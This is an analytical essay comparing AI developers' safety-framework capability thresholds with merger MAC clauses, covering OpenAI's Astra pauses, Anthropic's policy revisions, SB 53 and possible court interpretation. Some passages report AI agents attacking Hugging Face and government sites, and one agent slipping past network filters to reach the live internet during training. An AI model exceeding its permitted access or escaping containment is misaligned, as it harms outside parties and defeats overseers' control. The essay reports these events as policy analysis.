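The buyer and seller in a merger negotiate the MAC clause, and neither can change it alone after signing, whereas AI developers write their own commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Each framework sets the capability thresholds at which the developer is supposed to add safeguards or stop. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to follow such a framework, although they still choose most of its contents.

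### From a described ability to a duty

A threshold commitment works in four steps. The developer describes a dangerous ability, runs proxy tests for it, has someone decide whether a model has reached it, and then must do whatever the framework prescribes. OpenAI went through all four steps in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

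OpenAI can't test models on working power grids, so it relies on proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, describes tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't confirm it, so OpenAI also considers evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

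After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This is easier to establish than that Astra had reached the threshold. A buyer has to prove a material adverse effect (MAE), so doubt favors completing the merger, whereas OpenAI treated doubt as enough to trigger its duty. But the compliance document describes this as a step OpenAI has taken "out of an abundance of caution", rather than one it must take.

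The duty comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the voluntary policy that contains the threshold. The policy requires safeguards before release for models at the lower "High" level, and during development as well for Critical models. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the activities on Astra that fell short of new security controls and monitored the rest. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level.

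### Which words can be measured

The table splits some thresholds into parts that someone could check against a number or a plain fact and parts that need judgment.

| Document | Trigger | Measurable | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | The example of an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly", "serious potential" |
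| Same | Novel chemical or biological weapons: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A comparison with the best models of 2023 | "Functionally substitute", "primary barrier" |
| Same | Sabotage by AI systems: "plausible" that they could raise the odds of a global catastrophe | None | "Highly relied on", "moderate capacity", "plausible" |
| Same | Automated research: can replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles | Cost within a factor of five; the doubling | "Fully substitute", "substantially attributable" |
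| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Critical cybersecurity: working exploits in "many hardened" systems | Whether an exploit works; whether a person helped | "Many", "hardened", "critical" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Known biological or chemical threats: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | A comparison with the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful", "novice" |

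Most of the measurable parts of AI capability thresholds specify what to compare the model with, but not how large the difference must be. Similarly, the judge in *Hexion* chose an earnings measure and a comparison period for deciding whether a change was "material", but did not set a percentage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives several of its numbers in footnotes, mostly as examples. For novel weapons, the relevant team might have "millions of dollars available" and recent PhDs from top programs, and the model would have to replace one of a small number of specialists, "e.g., hundreds". The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The footnotes show roughly what Anthropic is worried about, but two evaluators could accept all of them and still disagree about whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist.

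The threshold for automated research comes closest to a formula. It is met if models replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

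Applying this formula still takes several judgments. Anthropic compares progress both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, which is a counterfactual estimate, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The formula also requires that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

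Google DeepMind and Meta have used similar mixtures. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind tied one level to AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling of that pace as an example. Its level for cyberattacks depended on whether a model would help attackers enough that severe additional harm could be expected. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" made the trigger depend on other companies' products, since a model would not meet it by giving terrorists only help they could already get elsewhere.

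### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was more precise about testing than its successors. It required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months, use at least 1 percent of a model's training computation to draw out its abilities, and leave a sixfold safety buffer before the next threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

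A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not fully followed this policy. One round of evaluations was three days late. The company had also replaced some of the specified test tasks without amending the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and run one set of tests that was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk. The revised policy of October 2024 extended the interval between evaluations to six months, dropped the fixed buffer, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a general duty to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

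Anthropic's reasons for dropping the old numbers resemble the usual arguments against defining an MAE numerically. The three-month interval made its staff rush, the science of evaluation wasn't good enough to set a buffer with confidence, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early. These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but an outsider could easily check whether a three-month deadline was met and would find it much harder to disprove a claim that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

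Anthropic's later changes both tightened and loosened its commitments. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states build weapons, and it split its threshold for AI research in two. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard, which no longer had to keep out sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees who might steal the model. That may be right, but the company was free to change its duty just before it had to meet it.

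By February 2026, the difficulty was in applying the thresholds' wording. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which partly avoided relying on that decision.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or already had the safeguards they required. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its reason is that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies may end up in the lead.

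The remaining duty to stop depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Judging whether either condition holds requires information about other companies that Anthropic admits it often won't have.

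Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research twice more. In February 2026 the test was whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could refer to progress itself or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified progress. In July it addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in that case, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

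OpenAI has also revised its categories. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. Harmful manipulation appears in the 2026 compliance document, but without defined tiers, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework and said the company needed a broader approach to increasingly capable models.

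### Who decides, waives and amends

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a separate body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board.

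The same two executives propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, so the trust cannot block a change. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to order an external review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

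OpenAI explained in 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who may accept or reject them. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance document, and important ones go to a board committee "for oversight", which is looser wording than requiring the committee's approval.

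Both companies have given themselves ways to depart from their plans without amending them. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises either to keep using the safeguard or to "track and report noteworthy changes". It can keep that promise by dropping the safeguard and disclosing the change. In a merger, the buyer can waive a condition that protects it, but the seller can't excuse itself. An AI developer both owes the duty and decides whether to excuse itself from it.

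### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately paused the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

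OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. The written threshold explains the limits on Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as required by the Preparedness Framework. It explains the wider pause less well, because the pause covered OpenAI's latest models generally and Astra had no part in the attack.

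The timing may also count against the threshold. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July. If that halt was the two-week pause and not just the earlier restrictions on code and tools, the pause began before OpenAI reached its finding on Astra.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a matter of judgment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety work. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

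The second pause had a different cause. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

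In its explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It did not mention a capability threshold. The assumption was precise, and one connection was enough to disprove it, but managers still decided how much to pause and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, according to Condon, and it resumed on October 1.

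During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI makes this a rule, training will depend both on whether a model has reached a described ability and on whether stated assumptions still hold. By November the company had introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

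The threshold clearly led to restrictions on one model, while the broader halts followed security failures and depended heavily on discretion. But without the threshold, OpenAI might not have been testing for this ability in early August, or have felt obliged to announce what it found.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its main requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

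The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, how it applies safeguards and how it decides whether to release a model. The law does not prescribe a threshold or require a developer to stop at one. But it defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

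A developer may change its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define a material change or set a standard for the justification. It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The word "material" also appears in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

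A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. A seller can sue a buyer who refuses to close the deal, but someone who thinks a developer has ignored a threshold can only complain to the attorney general or the press.

### Which document the law enforces

California's SB 53 may not enforce AI developers' best-known commitments. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. OpenAI likewise names its Frontier Governance Framework, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the law.

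The difference matters for a model like Astra. The top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's compliance document has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but it triggers a weaker duty. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified them. Under the compliance document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. That document covers publicly released models, but covers models used internally only "in some cases". Continuing to train a dangerous model could therefore break the voluntary Preparedness Framework without clearly breaking the compliance document, which is the policy OpenAI has designated under the law.

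OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, which gives the attorney general an argument for reading them together. The rule against misleading statements extends beyond the designated document, so a company could break it by falsely assuring the public that it was following a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, whatever its compliance framework contained.

### New York, the European Union and the Federal Trade Commission

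New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Lawmakers had originally voted to ban releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a vague standard that would have applied regardless of what a developer had promised. The amended act instead requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

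The European Union's rules cover more of the development process. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to define "measurable" tiers of risk and to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. In its compliance document, which is also its public summary for the code, OpenAI calls its cybersecurity tiers "measurable thresholds", but someone still has to judge which systems count as hardened and how many count as "many".

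The code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. They began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also request information and evaluate a model itself, so the developer's interpretation of a threshold is not necessarily final.

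In the rest of the United States, a published promise can become binding through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", which here means likely to affect their choices. The agency has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which no federal law had generally required them to publish. It usually obtains an order against repeating the conduct, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating such an order.

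A similar case about a capability threshold would be harder. The FTC would have to show that the safety promise mattered to customers and that the company had misled them rather than openly changed its mind. Careful wording also helps the developer. Anthropic describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so a customer could hardly claim to have relied on them as guarantees.

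### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute about a trigger arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring its own framework. It argued that a model at this level needed safeguards against acting contrary to its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

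OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined strong cyber abilities with "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. OpenAI said it had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

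OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the duty was and whether the facts triggered it. OpenAI had written the framework, chosen the proxies and employed the people who judged the results. Its critics argued that the text was clear, and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if it wanted a narrower rule.

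## How a court might read a vague capability threshold

An MAE excuses a buyer from its promise to complete a purchase, whereas a developer owes extra safeguards only once a model reaches the capability threshold. If a judge demands strong proof that either trigger has occurred and the evidence falls short, the buyer must still complete the purchase, but the developer does not have to add the safeguards.

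A judge could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the merger cases. Setting a high bar for the trigger, as those cases did, would mean that a threshold rarely bound anyone. But the reasoning behind the cases might support a low bar, because Delaware judges were strict partly out of suspicion that some buyers were looking for a way out of the deal, and in a dispute over a threshold the developer is the party that wants to get out of its commitment.

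No court seems to have interpreted a capability threshold yet, and nobody seems to have published a comparison with the merger cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". We can use the merger cases to help identify the questions a judge would face, but not to predict the answers.

### A release after mixed test results

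Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to apply extra safeguards before releasing any model that "could significantly help" a novice cause mass harm. The developer runs three tests on a new model and gets these hypothetical results.

| Test | Without the model | With the model | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about laboratory problems | Experts average 60% | Model scores 70% | Suggests yes |
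| Novices write a plan, which experts grade | 5 of 50 plans are workable | 15 of 50 plans are workable | Suggests yes |
| Novices carry out a harmless stand-in task in a laboratory | 5 of 50 succeed | 6 of 50 succeed | Suggests no |

The developer considers the laboratory trial the most realistic, concludes that the model has not reached the threshold, and releases it without the extra safeguards. California's attorney general sues the developer for breaking its own framework.

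The Delaware rule on the burden of proof doesn't apply straightforwardly here. In *Hexion*, the party claiming that the trigger had occurred was also trying to escape its promise. Here the attorney general claims that the model reached the threshold, and the developer is trying to escape. A plaintiff in a civil suit normally has to prove the violation, so the burden would probably fall on the attorney general. The Midas Project took a different view in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had itself said that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

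The burden of proof could decide the hypothetical case, because the laboratory trial is weak evidence for either side. With only 50 people in each group, the model's real effect could plausibly be anything from a 10-point fall in the success rate to a 14-point rise. That range is too wide for the attorney general to prove significant help or for the developer to rule it out.

A court would also have to decide how much help is "significant". Delaware judges look for harm that substantially threatens the whole company, and a judge taking a similar approach might look for a large rise in the share of novices who succeed at the practical task. By that standard, a rise from 10 to 12 percent would be too small. But a judge could also consider what is at stake. If 50 novices a year attempted an attack and succeeded at the same rates as in the trial, that rise would mean one more successful attack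 a year on average.

A judge would have few outside figures for assessing help given to novices. The judge in *Akorn* relied mainly on intuition and experience in deciding that a 21 percent loss of value was material, but he checked that figure against business conventions. One was the common definition of a bear market as a 20 percent fall in share prices. Another was the 10 to 20 percent change in a buyer's share price at which merging companies often agree to adjust their terms. There are no such conventions for help given to novices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power.

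Delaware's requirement that the harm last for years fits a capability threshold worst of all. Victims of an attack can't wait out the harm the way a long-term owner can wait out a bad year, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. The developer could argue that any help the model gave would be brief, because it can block dangerous requests soon after discovering them. That argument would fail if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because it could not recall the copies. A more sensible version of the requirement would be that the help is reliable, meaning that the model helps most novices who ask and not just an occasional lucky one.

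Laster counted risks that Fresenius had known about before signing, because the contract didn't exclude them. The case for ignoring known risks is even weaker for a capability threshold, which a developer writes because it has foreseen a danger. The developer's better argument is that help available elsewhere shouldn't count. SB 53 gives this some support. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". If the novices without the model also had no internet access, the planning exercise would overstate what the model added.

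The last question is what "could" means. It may mean that the model is able to help, which the attorney general would have to prove, or that the model might turn out to help. On the second reading, unresolved doubt would be enough, and two positive tests out of three leave plenty of doubt. In a merger case, Laster required more than a "mere risk" when the contract said "would reasonably be expected to", which suggests that "could" should require less. But in *IBP*, another merger case, the judge gave "could" no apparent effect.

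Developers' own conduct may support the wider meaning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* classed the model as High for cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold. Under either meaning, the judge should consider what the developer could have known at release, much as the judge in *Paragon* assessed the seller's forward-looking statement as of the closing. Neither an attack a year later nor a year without one would in itself prove whether the model had reached the threshold.

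| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden? | The attorney general must prove that the model reached the threshold | The developer must show that it had ruled this out |
| How much help? | A large rise in practical success | Any rise that matters given the possible deaths |
| How lasting? | Reliable help that the developer can't soon block | Enough for one attack |
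| Do known risks count? | Only help that novices can't get elsewhere | Yes, because the promise is about a known danger |
| What does "could" mean? | The model is able to help | Nobody can rule out that it would help |
| Result | The developer owed no extra safeguards | The developer broke its framework |

A judge might avoid choosing between these readings. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the main part of SB 53, leaves the thresholds to the developer, so the judge could ask only whether the developer had followed the procedure in its published framework. If the framework required safeguards whenever most tests were positive, the developer would lose. If it called for an overall judgment by a named committee, and the committee had met and explained why it trusted the laboratory trial, the developer would probably win, even if most outside experts disagreed.

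### Reasons to depart from the merger cases

A merger agreement is a private contract, but the duty to follow a framework comes from a statute, which judges interpret partly by its purpose. The attorney general would argue that lawmakers wanted to prevent catastrophes, so a judge should resolve doubts in favor of safeguards.

But lawmakers may have had a more modest purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own practices and government bodies check their claims. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* finds no "substantive safety mandates" in the law and contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have prohibited some deployments.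 According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers also removed SB 53's independent audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

Even if the purpose is only transparency, a very narrow reading would work against it, because the public learns little from a published threshold that means much less in court than it seems to mean on the developer's website.

The identity of the plaintiff also matters. Delaware judges often told disappointed buyers that they could have negotiated different wording. California's attorney general did not negotiate the developer's framework, and neither did the people the framework is supposed to protect. The attorney general also has no purchase price to bargain down with a weak claim, so a court has less reason to suspect a bluff. But an elected official can have other motives. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, a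 company spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

That suit also shows that a developer can harm outsiders. If a judge wrongly makes a buyer close, the loss falls on a company that signed the contract, but Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing health information, and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A judge who considers who would bear the harm from a mistake has good reason to set a lower bar than in a merger case.

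Finally, the first judge to interpret a threshold would have no line of earlier cases to follow. Strine was in a similar position in *IBP*, and later judges adopted his answer. Officials could influence the first ruling on an AI threshold by publishing guidance beforehand. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) expects courts to give weight to guidance from the agencies that implement California's AI laws. Without it, he expects years of litigation and conflicting rulings before the terms become reasonably clear.

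### Reasons to keep the bar high

SB 53 carries civil penalties, and courts are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear. The developer in the hypothetical could argue that nobody told it how much help counted as "significant". The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also uses the word "material", which is ambiguous in the way Kenneth Adams describes in *Material Is Ambiguous* (2023). The word could cover any risk that is more than trivial, or only one serious enough to change a decision about release.

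It is harder for a developer to argue that it lacked fair notice of what a threshold meant when it chose the wording itself. Judges often resolve an ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it. This rule seldom helps in large mergers, because lawyers for both sides negotiate the text. A developer can also fix unclear wording easily, since SB 53 lets it amend its framework without anyone's permission. OpenAI's critics made a similar point about GPT-5.3-Codex.

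The statute would only partly protect a developer that made an honest mistake. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. If the developer had announced that its release complied, and a judge later disagreed, the exception might defeat a claim about the announcement but would not defeat one about the missing safeguards.

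Judges may also hesitate to overrule engineers. Judges in business courts are used to evidence about earnings, but few could say whether a laboratory trial with 100 novices is more informative than a written test. Laster faced a similar difficulty in *Akorn*, where he had to assess the reliability of drug-testing records. But he could compare Akorn's practices with the FDA's detailed rules, and he heard from experts who had inspected many other drug companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessments of whether AI developers follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardized audits. Without comparable rules and experts, a judge may defer to the developer's committee.

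The developer also holds most of the evidence, and the attorney general lacks the contractual right of inspection that Fresenius had. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations, so a whistleblower might come forward. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and keep unredacted copies of the documents for five years. But getting the rest of the evidence may take a subpoena, which the developer might contest. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has said it engaged constructively with his office. If the attorney general has the burden of proof and can't get the full test results, the developer might win even if its model had reached the threshold. A judge could respond by requiring the developer to explain any gap in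 the evidence.

### Claims that avoid the threshold

An attorney general might prefer to sue over a duty that doesn't depend on a vague trigger. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three more times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says in its compliance framework that it will assign each new model a risk tier in several categories, including loss of control. The reports it published with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it was complying and that its Preparedness Framework, under which it did assess the models, remained the foundation of its approach.

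A judge could decide whether OpenAI had promised to assign a tier, and whether it had done so, without deciding how dangerous Astra was. Mirae similarly got out of its hotel purchase without a ruling on whether the pandemic's effect was material. A judge could also decide the nuisance claim in Bonta's lawsuit without interpreting the threshold, because that claim depends on whether OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangered the public. But even if the attorney general won on either ground, the public might not get the safeguards that the threshold was supposed to trigger. OpenAI could correct a missing tier by publishing one, and if the attorney general thought that tier was too low, a judge would still have to interpret the threshold.

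## Whether the economic case for vagueness holds for AI thresholds

A vague capability threshold that judges find hard to interpret might still be worth having if it made developers more careful than a precise one would. For mergers, Choi and Triantis argue that a vague clause can do this because lawsuits over it are expensive. The seller of a damaged company has a weak case, so suing isn't worth the cost. AI thresholds poorly meet the conditions this argument relies on: a counterparty with money at stake, an informed party that must pay to prove its case, a court that is right more often than wrong, and legal costs in proportion to what the lawsuit could win.

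### Who has money at stake and who knows the facts

A buyer that overlooks a collapse in the target's business pays full price for a damaged company, so it watches closely. Nobody has quite the same incentive to watch an AI developer. Customers mostly want the new model. The people an attack might kill have far more to lose than any buyer, but they don't know in advance that they will be the victims, and SB 53 gives them no right to sue. California's attorney general can sue but has no investment to protect.

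Shareholders come closer to the role of a merger counterparty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. American securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in such a filing, so Anthropic had a financial reason to be candid about the threshold. But investors would often lose money if the company stopped work on a model, so they can want accurate warnings without wanting safeguards.

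A buyer can learn something from a seller's decision to sue because the seller knows its own business best. An AI developer can release its model without suing anyone, so the attorney general, who knows less about the model, has to go to court instead. High legal costs then discourage the attorney general equally whether the model is dangerous or safe.

A legislature could restore the seller's role by making developers prove that a model is below the threshold before they release it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is worth $500 million and a reviewer is right 60 percent of the time. Applying for approval would be worth $300 million to a developer with a safe model and $200 million to one with a dangerous model. To deter only the developer with the dangerous model, the application would have to cost between $200 million and $300 million, and testing is unlikely to cost that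 much. If the reviewer were right 90 percent of the time, the range would be $50 million to $450 million, and an extensive evaluation might cost enough to fall within it.

Even then, the developer would have to know which kind of model it had. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes evidence that has several plausible interpretations and reports that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. A developer that doesn't know which kind of model it has can reveal only how confident it is.

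### Anthropic's factor of two

Choi and Triantis's argument requires only that a court judge somewhat more accurately than a coin toss. This could be hard even when a threshold contains a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*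 (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's wider investigation found capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

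Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 is less than two, so nothing here shows that the company misstated it, but a reader of the public version couldn't tell how close it was to the threshold. An estimate centered on two, with a range that wide, gives a judge about an even chance of being right, and screening fails completely at even odds. A judge would do better if the estimate were 1.1 or 5, but the parties would be less likely to dispute those cases.

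### A stake of $1 million

If a court is right 60 percent of the time, a good claim for SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is worth $600,000 and a bad one $400,000. Legal costs would have to fall between these two figures to discourage only the bad claims.

But the attorney general doesn't know which kind of claim the state has. Suppose the office thinks there is an even chance that a model reached the threshold, which makes the claim worth $500,000 on average. If a lawsuit costs $450,000, the office sues whether or not the model is dangerous, and if it costs $550,000, the office never sues, so no cost makes it sue only over the dangerous models. The calculation also assumes that the office considers only money, when an attorney general may reasonably spend more than $1 million to establish a principle.

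The developer's side of the calculation is worse. If the attorney general sued after every release, adding the required safeguards would lower the developer's chance of losing from 60 to 40 percent and its expected penalty by $200,000. If the safeguards also delayed the release by a month and cost $100 million in revenue, another invented figure, the penalty would have to be $500 million to justify them on its own. Even if the attorney general somehow sued only over real violations, the penalty would have to be about $167 million. Developers do spend heavily on safeguards, so they must have other reasons, such as their reputation, their liability for harm and their own fear of a catastrophe.

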